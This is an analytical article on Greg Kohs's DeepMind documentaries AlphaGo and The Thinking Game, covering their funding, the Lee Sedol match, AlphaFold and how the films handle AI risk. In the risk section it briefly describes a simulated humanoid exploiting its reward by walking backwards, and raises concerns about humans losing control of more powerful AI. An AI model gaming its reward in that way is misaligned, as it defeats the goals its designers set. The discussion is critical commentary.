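# Greg Kohs's documentaries on DeepMind: AlphaGo and The Thinking Game

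## Greg Kohs and the terms on which he filmed DeepMind

Greg Kohs is an American documentary filmmaker who has made two feature films inside DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016 between DeepMind's program for the board game Go and the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory and ran it until 2026, through several years of work on artificial general intelligence and a hard problem in biology. Both films premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York. Kohs directed and shot both, and Gary Krieg was a producer on each.

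Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and its full name has been Google DeepMind since 2023. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any cognitive task a person can do. In 2010 no machine could reliably tell a cat from a dog. Hassabis still thought that AGI was achievable and that its makers should proceed safely and deliberately, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026).

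Hassabis came to AI through games. He took up chess at four, had won enough money from it by eight to buy a computer, and at 13 was the second-highest rated player in the world under 14, according to Fast Company Middle East. Before university he worked at the games studio Bullfrog, where he wrote simple AI for the characters in *Theme Park*. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Both films show him as chief executive, a title he gave up in August 2026. He is now chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Nolan (2026), *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory day to day.

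### Kohs before DeepMind

Kohs filmed American football before he filmed technology. The fullest account of his career in connection with DeepMind is The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report by Ben Cohen. Kohs spent ten years at NFL Films, where he operated the "weasel cam", scurrying around stadiums to look for emotion away from the field. He still says he aims to give audiences "goosebumps". The Los Angeles Times review, *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017), found the same drama on and off the field in *AlphaGo* as in his Emmy-winning football work. The National Football League owns NFL Films, so Kohs learned his trade at a company funded by the organisation it filmed.

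His independent documentaries were much smaller productions. *Song Sung Blue* (2008) is about Mike and Claire Sardina, a couple who performed Neil Diamond's songs as Lightning & Thunder. It won the jury and audience awards for documentary at the Slamdance festival, and Craig Brewer remade it as a Hollywood feature in 2025, with Hugh Jackman and Kate Hudson. *The Great Alone* is about Lance Mackey, who survived cancer and won the Iditarod sled-dog race four times; John Sayles has written a script for a dramatised version. In Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, a February 2025 interview with Kohs and Krieg, Kohs said he made *Song Sung Blue* hoping to help the couple. He was openly on his subjects' side years before he met Hassabis. He was also already telling the kind of story found in both DeepMind films, which are about a small team attempting something that looked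 out of reach, although a laboratory with Google's money behind it is an unusual underdog.

### How the commission arose

The first film began when Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, an in-house group that makes films and campaigns for Google, whether it could send someone to record the coming match in Seoul. Krieg, who was working there at the time, knew Kohs from Nike commercials. Kohs had also done work for the Creative Lab, so the group already trusted him as a filmmaker.

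The project soon grew beyond the original request. To tell a more complete story, the crew went to London in the weeks before the match to film the "code lock", the point after which the engineers could no longer change their program. Krieg told Ain't It Cool News that by the second day in Seoul, they knew they had a feature film. On its page for *AlphaGo*, Moxie Pictures describes the finished film's journey from Oxford through the backstreets of Bordeaux to DeepMind's offices and then to Seoul.

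According to the Express Tribune, Hassabis approached Kohs nearly a decade ago and asked how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. This account and the earlier one can both be true, since the request for a crew could have gone through the Creative Lab and Hassabis could have had this conversation with Kohs later. But the Express Tribune's account is third-hand, paraphrased from the Journal's report, and gives no firm date. Kohs and Krieg did not mention Hassabis's question when Ain't It Cool News asked them how the project began.

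If Hassabis did put it that way, the question suggests that he expected historians to want the footage, which helps explain why a company would allow filming for years with no ending in sight. It is harder to say what else he meant, because the Manhattan Project stands for both an enormous, secret scientific effort and a weapon that frightened some of the people who made it. The Express Tribune discusses only the historic scale.

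### Years inside the laboratory

After *AlphaGo*, Kohs and Krieg kept filming at DeepMind, though accounts differ on the dates. The Ain't It Cool News interviewer says Kohs had been filming Hassabis since 2016. The Express Tribune reports that Kohs and Krieg spent 2018 to 2024 among the researchers. Google, in its announcement of the YouTube release, and The Film Collaborative, on its distributor's page for *The Thinking Game*, both say the filming lasted five years.

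These fit together fairly well. The year 2016 refers to the making of the first film, when Kohs met Hassabis. Kohs recalls that he and Krieg began to think about a possible Nobel Prize within the first year of filming, about six years before it came in October 2024, which fits a start in 2018. The five years may cover only the shooting, not the editing before the premiere on 7 June 2024, but nobody has broken the figure down.

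Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that he and Krieg had clearance to go anywhere in the laboratory, provided they did not tell any team what they had learned from another. According to the Express Tribune, this included secure areas that DeepMind kept hidden even from some of its staff. Kohs operated the camera alone and did much of his filming with Hassabis during Hassabis's commutes and at his home between ten at night and four in the morning. He could work this way because he was his own cinematographer, but he also depended for years on Hassabis's goodwill.

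Permission to film in a room is different from permission to show the footage. Kohs and Krieg had seen confidential work by several teams, so presumably somebody at DeepMind or Google checked the material before release. Neither the filmmakers nor the company has said publicly who did this or whether anything was cut as a result.

The filmmakers also had to choose among DeepMind's many lines of research. One team was trying to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem about fifty years old. Kohs knew nothing about it, but he read that whoever solved it might win a Nobel Prize. He and Krieg then added a card to their planning board with a doodle of a medal and the code name "ABBA", chosen to avoid jinxing the outcome. When Hassabis asked about the card, they told him only the code name. Krieg, however, recalled that on their first day with the protein team nobody expected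 a Nobel, and progress looked many years away. Kohs agreed that they filmed more head-scratching than anything else.

The story of the card is useful evidence of how the film took shape, because it shows that Kohs and Krieg had marked out the ending they hoped for long before the result was in. They filmed the years of doubt as they happened, which a crew arriving after the success could not have done. But if the protein work had failed, *The Thinking Game* would have needed a different ending and perhaps a different subject, and research with no prospect of a medal probably had less chance of reaching the screen.

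### Money, copyright and final cut

Google paid for *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright, according to the Express Tribune. Since the film's release, critics have argued over whether a documentary funded by the organisation it depicts amounts to promotion.

The copyright matters at least as much as the money. A film's owner can ordinarily decide where it appears, in which version and at what price. In November 2025 Google put all of *The Thinking Game* on DeepMind's YouTube channel for free to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. An independent owner might have done the same, but would have given up the income from sales and rentals.

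Google was also tied to the production through one of the credited production companies, a creative agency called Across the Pond. The agency "started life inside Google" and still works with it, according to APA's *Across the Pond*, a trade-body profile in the agency's own words. In January 2019, when filming was already under way, Atkins (2019), in *Across The Pond appoints a new creative chief*, listed DeepMind as a client of the agency alongside Google and YouTube.

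The Film Collaborative names two executive producers, Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes. Ads of the World's *Fort Box* page, for a 2019 Google advertisement, credits a Tom Dore as Across the Pond's head of production. Its *Inside Google DeepMind* page, for a November 2023 campaign, lists a "Jonathan Filde" as DeepMind's creative leader, almost certainly Fildes with a letter missing. So Dore seems to have come from an agency that worked for DeepMind, and Fildes from DeepMind itself. An executive producer may approve cuts or merely lend a name, and nothing public shows what either man did on the film. Still, DeepMind was probably closer to the production than the word "funded" suggests.

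The record is thinner for *AlphaGo*, and who paid for it is not public. Moxie Pictures lists itself as the production company, with Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers and Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot as producers, but names no funder. The Tribeca programme entry, *AlphaGo* (Hollander, 2017), names no funder either. It does list a sales agent, Submarine, for the United States and abroad, which suggests that the makers offered the film to distributors in the usual way. Netflix later carried the film, and it is now free on YouTube. Since the job came through Google Creative Lab, Google very likely paid at least for the crew that went to London and Seoul, but this is an inference.

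It is also not public who had final cut, the right to decide which version audiences see, on either film. Google owns the copyright to *The Thinking Game*, so it would normally have had final cut on that film unless its contract with Kohs said otherwise. In practice, Kohs may have been free to edit as he chose. The Express Tribune reports that Hassabis trusted Kohs's instinct for human emotion over corporate messaging. Final cut matters when the two sides disagree about a scene, and nothing in the interviews hints that they did.

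### The filmmakers' method

Kohs called himself clueless about the science at the start. He told Ain't It Cool News that after filming he would go back to his hotel and look up the terms he had heard, or read the transcript of a meeting to work out what it had been about. He liked to tell the scientists, "Explain it to me like a five-year-old," and said they worked hard to oblige him.

Kohs and Krieg had studied proteins so closely that test audiences couldn't follow their early cuts, and they had to cut back the science. This was sensible for a general audience, but it also removed some of what an informed viewer would need to judge the work on screen.

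Hassabis encouraged the same approach. According to Krieg, he told the filmmakers early on to concentrate on why DeepMind was doing its work rather than how. Krieg liked this as a storyteller because it put people at the centre, and Kohs had been filming people under strain since his football days, so Hassabis need not have imposed it. Yet it is unusual for the subject of a documentary to suggest its focus, and this focus suited him, since reasons are much harder for an outsider to check than methods, which can be tested against results. The researchers who gave their reasons on camera had also already committed their careers to the project.

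Kohs has said little about AI in general. In the Ain't It Cool News interview he talks about access, secrecy and the difficulty of the science, and the interviewer never raises AI risk or Kohs's independence from Google. In *THE THINKING GAME*, Elkon introduces another interview, which covers how the project came about and its "top secret elements". Kohs appeared at the premiere of *AlphaGo* in April 2017 with Hassabis, the DeepMind researcher David Silver, the Go professional Fan Hui and the journalist Cade Metz. The American Go Association (2017) quoted only Fan Hui and Silver from the evening, and both spoke of using AI to solve other problems.

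That leaves critics to work out his opinions from the films. Sloan Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says that Kohs seems to accept the idea that machines will help people to be better people, and notes that the ethics of AI comes up only in passing. That reading of his views is a guess, and Kohs has said little to confirm or correct it.

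## AlphaGo (2017): the match against Lee Sedol

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. The players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent surrounds it and takes it off the board. The player who controls more territory at the end wins.

The rules of Go take a few minutes to learn, but the game is very hard to play well, and for a long time it was even harder for computers. A chess player has about 20 possible moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 200. To look four moves ahead, a computer would have to check about 160,000 sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. It is also difficult to tell who is winning a game of Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea, but the worth of a Go stone depends on the stones around it, and strong players often explain a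 move by saying that it felt right. Before 2015, the best Go programs played like good amateurs, and many researchers thought a win over a top professional was a decade away.

### How the program worked

DeepMind's program, also called AlphaGo, avoided most of this calculation by learning which moves were worth considering. In Coconote's transcript of the film, *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel explains the program while visiting the commentators during game two. It had two neural networks, systems that learn patterns from examples. The "policy network" picked out moves that a strong human player might make, and the "value network" estimated the chance of winning from a position. The program then searched through sequences of the likelier moves, often 50 or 60 moves deep, and used the value network to judge the resulting positions.

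DeepMind first trained the program to imitate strong amateurs, using 100,000 games downloaded from the internet. The program then played millions of games against versions of itself and improved by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward for winning. Accounts differ on the figures, and MIT Technology Review reports 160,000 human games and 30 million games of self-play.

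The program played for the highest chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When ahead, it would give up points to make the win safer. Professionals at first took these "slack" moves for mistakes, because human players tend to treat a big lead in points as a sign that they are winning.

### Fan Hui in London

Fan Hui, the European champion, who had left China for France at 18, is the first person in the film to lose to the program. Hassabis invited him to London by email to see "an exciting Go project", and Fan wondered whether DeepMind wanted to scan his brain. In October 2015 he played five formal games and lost them all. No program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap before. The film leaves out that Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

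During his match against AlphaGo, Fan Hui went out alone for about an hour. "I don't understand myself anymore," he says of losing to a program. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, his wife told him to stay off the internet, where people were calling him an amateur. DeepMind then asked him to return as an adviser, and he spent whole days playing the program to find its weaknesses.

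He found a big weakness. In some positions the program misjudged which groups of stones were alive and which were dead, errors the engineers called delusions. They had not fixed the problem by the time they had to stop changing the code. In a test shortly before the match in Seoul, the program lost a game in a way that one engineer thought would have looked extremely foolish in public.

Kohs joined the project only for the Seoul match, and DeepMind had already arranged to film Fan's games in London, so the footage of his defeat is probably the company's own. Fan is the film's main guide. He speaks simply about fear and embarrassment, which helps viewers who have never played Go. But he was working with DeepMind by then, and The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?* calls him a convert to AlphaGo.

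### The five games in Seoul

Lee Sedol had won 18 world titles and was famous for inventive, aggressive play. In the film, he predicts that he will win 5–0 or 4–1. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), a syndicated New York Times interview, he recalled accepting the match without much thought. He expected it to be fun, "but fun with the presumption that I was going to win".

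Lee lost the first game on 9 March 2016. At one point he looked up out of habit to read his opponent's face, but he could learn nothing from the expression of Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who was placing stones for AlphaGo.

The match's most famous move was move 37 of game two, when the program played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. The enemy stone was on the fourth line from the edge and the program's stone on the fifth, which is unusually high. This was conventionally considered bad play because it let the opponent build solid territory underneath. The commentators suspected a mistake. Lee was outside smoking when Huang placed the stone, and after he came back he thought for more than 12 minutes before answering.

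Somebody at DeepMind then looked up the program's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, which was about 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also reports this figure. It measures how unusual the move was for a person, not how good it was. The program had learned from human games that people do not play there, but its search picked the move anyway. This is the best evidence in the film that the program had gone beyond imitation.

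It is less clear whether the move won the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive and says the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. One speaker in the film says the game "turned on its axis" at that moment. But the professional Go player An Younggil thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

Lee lost the match when he lost game three, and he apologised to the audience. He was behind again in game four when, on move 78, he wedged a stone into the middle of the program's territory. The Chinese champion Gu Li called the move a "God's play". The program's estimate of its chances soon dropped sharply, and it began to play moves that neither the commentators nor its developers could explain. It eventually resigned.

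The developers looked up this move as well and found a probability of 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. This probably helps explain the collapse, because the search spends little effort on moves that the policy network rates as very unlikely, so the program had hardly worked out a reply. According to Crosbie's *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, Lee said it was the only good move he could see. Kohs told the audience at the premiere that this was when he knew he had a film, although Krieg has dated that realisation to the second day in Seoul.

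When he retired, Lee attributed his win to a likely bug, because the program had answered his move in an unusual way that gave him an opening (CNN, 2019). This fits the film's account of the weeks before the match, when the developers knew about the delusions but ran out of time to fix them. Lee still had to find the move that triggered one, with his clock running down, after three defeats in front of an enormous audience.

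The developers spent much of game five worrying that AlphaGo was failing again, as it had in game four. Hassabis (2016) wrote at the time, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, that the game was close until the very end. Lee resigned after 280 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

### How the film portrays defeat

Most viewers cannot read a Go board, so Kohs keeps the camera close on Lee's face while Lee frowns, flinches or slaps the side of his head, then cuts to the developers watching a percentage on a screen. The Verge's reviewer thought this worked wonderfully, especially alongside Lee's calm remarks after each game. The program took a minute or a minute and a half over its moves however much Lee was struggling, which the reviewer considered a kind of torture.

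The score, by Volker Bertelmann, who records as Hauschka, also guides the viewer's emotions. The Los Angeles Times called it propulsive, but The Verge's reviewer found it oddly conspicuous and compared its cues to those of reality television. Both descriptions seem fair. A film about people looking at a board needs help to create tension, which Kohs had learned to do at NFL Films.

The winners take surprisingly little pleasure in winning. After game three, one member of the team says, "I couldn't celebrate," because he had watched Lee try so hard. Hassabis says that, as a games player himself, he feels ambivalent. One Room With A View (2017) considered the developers' wish to see a human prevail perhaps the most interesting part of the film.

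The philosopher Carissa Véliz felt little when she read about the match in the news, but the documentary astounded her because almost everyone in it looked troubled. In *A Sad Victory* (Practical Ethics, 2019), she wrote that the result did not feel like a win for humanity, the way curing a disease would. She allowed that the sadness might just be sympathy or nostalgia, but thought it might also be a warning that new technology does not always make life better. Kohs deserves some credit for keeping material that can leave viewers uneasy about AlphaGo's victory, though the developers' unease also makes them more likeable.

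The ending is much more hopeful. After the last game, Lee says he has found the reason he plays Go. Another speaker says move 37 led to move 78 and to a new attitude in Lee, whose "humanness was expanded", and hopes the technology will do the same for everyone. Fan Hui speaks last, saying "maybe it's just the beginning", according to shira.club's *AlphaGo (2017) English Subtitles*.

The claim about Lee is a plausible description of how he felt that week. It is very weak evidence about how AI affects people, because it rests on one man, who won one game and then lost the next.

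### What the film includes about AI's dangers

Two well-known writers on catastrophic risk appear in the film. Upcarta's copy of the cast list includes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Eye for Film's list includes Martin Rees, the British astronomer who has written about threats to civilisation.

Neither Bostrom nor Rees gets much time. The discussion of danger falls between games two and three and takes up roughly 340 of the transcript's 11,000 or so words. That is about 3%, or under three minutes of a 90-minute film. The transcript has no speakers' names, so it is hard to say which lines belong to either man.

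The passage starts reassuringly, with one speaker calling the program very simple and nowhere near "full AI". Another complains that any conversation about risk brings out a picture of the Terminator, and that people's habit of treating AI systems as human makes their real effects harder to understand. Somebody says today's AI is closer to "a smart washing machine".

A speaker then grants that people are right to see a danger, because developers might keep improving these systems without noticing when they become dangerous. This is the film's most serious statement about risk, and it is immediately followed by the reply that people are already thinking about the problem. A speaker who is evidently from DeepMind says that the company is leading talks about a working group on best practice with firms such as IBM and Microsoft. The last speaker before game three begins is glad that leading researchers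 are in touch with academics about the long term.

Nobody in the film explains what crossing the threshold would look like, who would notice, or what a company should do if it was getting close. Nor does anyone question whether the companies building AI should organise its oversight. In 2016 these questions seemed remote to most people, and a film about a Go match did not have to settle them. But Kohs had Bostrom on camera and spent so little time on the subject that a viewer could easily forget it came up.

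### Release and reviews

After the Tribeca premiere, *AlphaGo* opened in New York cinemas on 29 September 2017 and in Los Angeles the next month, with a limited release in Britain. It won documentary awards at the Denver and Warsaw festivals and a science prize at Traverse City. It became free to watch on YouTube in March 2020, a date supported in part by The Loop's 24 March post, *AlphaGo full documentary movie* (2020).

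Reviewers mostly liked the film. The Los Angeles Times called it lively and compelling. Joshua Speiser (2018), in Film Threat, gave it four stars out of five and praised Kohs for avoiding a routine story of man against machine. He thought playing the program seemed to strengthen the players' spirit. Jennie Kermode (2017), in Eye for Film, also gave it four stars. She thought Lee looked like a youth at the start of the tournament and a man by the end.

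The objections were mainly about what the match was supposed to mean. The Verge's reviewer enjoyed the film but found its lesson, that you fight on and learn something, too limited for the wider problems of AI. The reviewer argued that few people will face a single opponent across a table, and that they are more likely to deal with star ratings they cannot contest and algorithms they do not fully understand. Sloan Science & Film complained that Kohs made little effort to get beyond conference rooms. The Georgia Straight's *VIFF 2017* (2017) recommended the film as an account of the match but found it a little too much in awe of the technology. It pointed out that the film quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov on the strength of a human working with a machine "without considering who built the machine".

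Kermode, by contrast, thought Kohs was wise to keep talk of superintelligence out of the film. Her view would be persuasive if *AlphaGo* were only a sports film, as it is for most of its length. But the ending invites viewers to apply Lee's experience to everybody, so it is reasonable to ask about people who lose to a machine and gain nothing from it.

### What happened to Lee and to Go

Lee submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In the 2024 New York Times interview, he said that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing". He had thought of Go as an art, an extension of the player's personality, and said he retired because he "could no longer enjoy the game".

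Lee may have found his reason to play in March 2016 and lost it over the next three years as programs grew even stronger. The film ends at the happiest point in the story, before anyone could know what followed.

Lee's later statements about AI vary with the occasion. In March 2024 he visited Google Korea for its 20th anniversary. In *8 years later*, a post on Google's blog, Lee (2024) said he was quite optimistic about AI in daily life as long as people could set clear principles for it. He sounded less enthusiastic in an interview he gave to Google Korea during the same visit. *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports him saying that the program had played so well that it left him feeling alienated, and that learning Go from AI was like looking at the answer sheet. The Google post includes neither remark.

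Lee returned to the subject several times around the tenth anniversary in 2026. On 9 March he appeared at a product launch by the AI company Enhans, in the hotel where he had played the match, according to Ground News' *Lee Sedol marks AlphaGo anniversary with AI collaboration* (2026). Hassabis's anniversary essay the next day quoted Lee calling the program a "roadmap from the future". The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave him a plaque at a Google event in Seoul on 29 April. Lee now teaches at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. He has made his peace with the match in public, though much of the evidence comes from events held by companies that sell AI.

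There is more support for the film's broader hope that the technology would improve human players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to judge each move by comparing its win rate with those of alternatives. The quality of play stayed much the same for 66 years, then began to climb after 2016 and 2017, according to Scientific American. Players also started to try new moves earlier in their games.

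*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found little change in human play after AlphaGo's debut and a clear gain only once players had free programs and analysis tools to study with, so watching Lee lose did not cause the improvement by itself. The gain was concentrated in the first 50 moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, puts it at more than half a percentage point within a year and two points in under two years, with younger players improving considerably more. It also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where Go players in the army had no access to the new software and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did.

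That is good evidence that AI made professionals better, but researchers are using one strong program to grade players who study with similar programs. A player who memorises the openings the program rates highly will score well even without understanding them. The gains are concentrated in the opening, which suggests that memorisation explains some of them. Lee meant something similar by the answer sheet.

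Lee has since also questioned who benefits from AI. He told a business forum in July 2026 that he had expected it to raise the general level of Go and put an end to dominant champions. Instead, he said, lower-ranked players now find it almost impossible to beat the top ones, who use and understand AI better. Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, reports that he expects the same division in the rest of society. Lee also admitted that when DeepMind's later program AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, he could not even be amazed by it, because he could not understand the purpose of its moves.

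## The Thinking Game (2024): Hassabis, AGI and its risks

*The Thinking Game* covers most of Hassabis's life in 83 minutes and treats the Seoul match as one episode in his pursuit of AGI. The film opens with somebody showing objects to a chatbot called Alpha, which mistakes a squash racket for a badminton racket and repeats the mistake after being corrected. It then shows news clips about an AI "arms race" and the first global AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Hassabis then says his life's goal is to build AGI and use it on the hardest problems in science. He compares AGI's importance to that of electricity or fire.

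### From chess to a general learning machine

Kohs moves back and forth in time, but the story really begins at a chess tournament in Liechtenstein when Hassabis was about 12. After ten hours against a former Danish champion, he was so tired that he resigned a game he could have drawn by sacrificing his queen. His opponent laughed and showed him the move. Hassabis recalls wondering whether everyone in the hall was wasting their minds, when 300 such brains working together might cure cancer. The rest of the film builds on this thought: if intelligence is what people lack most, a machine that supplies more of it could help with every other problem.

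Hassabis met Shane Legg while studying neuroscience. AI was then "almost an embarrassing word" in universities, so he persuaded Legg to start a company with him. Investors wanted to know what the product was. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the first big backer even though Hassabis refused to move to Silicon Valley. DeepMind was so secretive in its first two years that one job candidate messaged his wife the address in case he was kidnapped.

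DeepMind's first success was a program that learned to play old Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, not the rules. It used Q-learning, an old kind of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run. After every move, it adjusts its estimate for that move towards the reward it has just received plus its highest estimate for the new situation. DeepMind used a neural network to make the estimates, so the method could work on raw images.

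For some time the program couldn't score a point at *Pong*, but three months after its first win, no human could beat it. In *Breakout*, it matched the best human players after 300 games, and after 200 more it had learned to tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. The same algorithm then learned to play about 50 games. One speaker calls this the first example of anything that deserved to be called general intelligence. That overstates the result, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

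The film then turns to Go, where it keeps move 37 but cuts straight from there to Lee Sedol's resignation. It skips the game he won, so a viewer who hasn't seen *AlphaGo* could easily think the program never lost. In 2017 the program played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in China. According to one speaker, the Chinese government ordered broadcasters to cut the feed during the first game, when Ke was losing. Another calls the program China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science, and says it "launched an AI space race".

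The timing gives this claim some support, since China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 two months after the match. But officials must have started work on a plan of that size well before Ke played, and Kohs cites no Chinese official or document to support the claim. If Go did influence the plan, the Seoul match a year earlier is a more likely cause.

DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which learned without any human games. A team member says it could start the morning playing chess at random, be superhuman by tea and be the strongest player in history by dinner. AlphaStar played *StarCraft*, a fast war game in which players can't see what their opponents are doing. It started by predicting what a human would do next, and at first lost to a weak amateur on the staff. It later beat professionals ten times in a row before losing a live exhibition game to a player known as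 MaNa.

The film presents the games as leading up to the work on protein structure, and a speaker says they were always just a proving ground for the algorithms. But in the footage, DeepMind's usual methods do badly on proteins, and a researcher admits that the team had been "slightly naive". A program can play as many games of Go as its computers allow, but the protein team had only the structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. AlphaFold learned mainly from those examples rather than by trial and error. DeepMind's experience with games surely helped, but AlphaFold is weak evidence that learning games leads to AGI.

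### AlphaFold and the protein problem

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and with some proteins every attempt fails. Since the 1960s, biologists have thought it should be possible to calculate the shape from the amino acid sequence alone.

CASP tests how well research teams can do this. Every two years, its organisers give them the sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, then score their predictions. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four such distances. The film treats a score above 90 as solving the problem.

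DeepMind first entered in 2018, at CASP13, and won. AlphaFold made the most accurate prediction for 25 of the 43 proteins in the hardest category, and the team beat the runner-up by nearly 50%. But the predictions weren't good enough for a biologist to use. One team member says they turned out to be "the best in the world at a problem the world's not good at". Some of his colleagues thought the project was a fool's errand. These are the best scenes in the film, because they show capable people realizing that they had achieved very little by winning.

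Hassabis responded by setting up a "strike team" with more knowledge of biology, led by John Jumper, which rebuilt the system. The new version, which the film hardly explains, compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network used many such clues to work out the whole shape.

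The next contest, CASP14, took place during the 2020 lockdown. One researcher describes trying to solve protein folding in one room while her husband tried to make robots walk in another. The team spent longer on ORF8, a coronavirus protein that dampens the immune system, than it had on any earlier target.

AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, but in the hardest category it was 87, so "solved", which Google also uses, is slightly generous even by the film's own standard. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape without explaining how the chain folds into it, and a single prediction is less useful for proteins that change shape as they work. It was still an enormous advance, because the best predictions two years earlier had been of little practical use, while many of AlphaFold's were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

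The film's last ten minutes show the team celebrating and then deciding what to do with AlphaFold. They chose to predict the shape of every known protein and give the results away, rather than run a service for scientists who sent in sequences. DeepMind released the code and the first structures in July 2021, and the free database passed 200 million structures in July 2022. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

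Speakers also hope that AlphaFold will help with Alzheimer's disease, cancer and plastic waste. A predicted structure can save a laboratory months of work, but it is an early step towards a drug, and most candidate drugs fail later for other reasons.

### The dangers that the film raises

Kohs gives the risks of AI a little over six minutes, at least twice their share of *AlphaGo*. He also lets his speakers express much more worry than in the earlier film.

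The first long passage interrupts AlphaStar's match against MaNa. Somebody at DeepMind points out that people who grew up playing games see *StarCraft* as fun, while the public may see something military. Another speaker says, "You can't look at gunpowder and only make a firecracker." City AM's *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie* identifies him as the writer Kenneth Cukier. Others predict more powerful surveillance and wars too fast for people to follow. One asks how people could keep power forever over something much more powerful than themselves. This speaker may well be the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often asks that question.

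Somebody then compares Hassabis to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The reply, evidently from Hassabis, is that Oppenheimer and his colleagues got caught up in the excitement and thought about the morals of their work too late. He says scientists should first study a powerful technology under controlled conditions. He also rejects the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things", because breaking things and fixing them afterwards is too risky with AI. If Hassabis did ask Kohs how to document a new Manhattan Project, he seems to have been thinking of the scientists' mistake as well as the project's scale.

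The second passage comes after the disappointment of CASP13 and turns to AGI. One speaker asks what an AGI's main goal should be and, if it is to keep humans happy, which humans that means and what counts as happiness. A DeepMind researcher worries that AI systems that seem human exploit a weakness in their users. Other speakers expect disinformation and psychological manipulation to get much worse. One compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and says society must think about who will lose their jobs and how to support them.

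The film has already shown the problem of goals on a small scale, as a joke. Half an hour earlier, researchers reward a simulated humanoid for standing up and moving, and it learns to walk backwards because that scores well enough. The researchers hadn't asked for this, but their reward didn't rule it out. Kohs doesn't connect the two scenes, though doing so would have helped viewers see why a badly chosen goal might be dangerous in a more capable system.

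Hassabis says he never worries that AGI might be far off, only that it may come "faster than we can really prepare for". At a talk soon after CASP13, he guessed that AGI would take about a dozen more big breakthroughs and hoped to see it in his lifetime. In the 2023 footage, he thinks it is pretty close.

The speakers describe the remedies much more vaguely than the dangers. They call for care, cooperation between countries, new institutions and support for displaced workers, but none of them says what an institution would do, or whether it could order DeepMind to stop. The idea that laboratories should stop appears only when protesters shout "Pause AI!" The passage ends with a speaker calling the arrival of AGI the most important moment people have ever faced. Kohs then cuts to Hassabis, who says his dream was to create useful technologies on the way to AGI, and soon afterwards tells the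 protein team that there is "no time to lose". Working quickly on proteins isn't reckless, and Hassabis is entitled to treat it differently from AGI. But by cutting to an example of benefits, Kohs leaves the question of control unanswered.

### Whether AGI is coming anyway

"AGI is coming, whether we do it here at DeepMind or not," says one member of the lab, who concludes that people had better create institutions to protect themselves. Elsewhere in the film, a speaker says it will matter who builds AI and how. Together, the two statements form a familiar argument for building AGI, which is that if somebody will build it regardless, careful people should build it first.

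The case has some force, because if DeepMind had closed in 2024, its rivals would have carried on and probably hired its staff. The laboratory would have lost its influence without preventing much. But "AGI is coming" may mean that somebody will build it one day, or that it will arrive just as soon without DeepMind. The second claim is much harder to believe, and the date is very important because Hassabis fears there won't be enough time to prepare.

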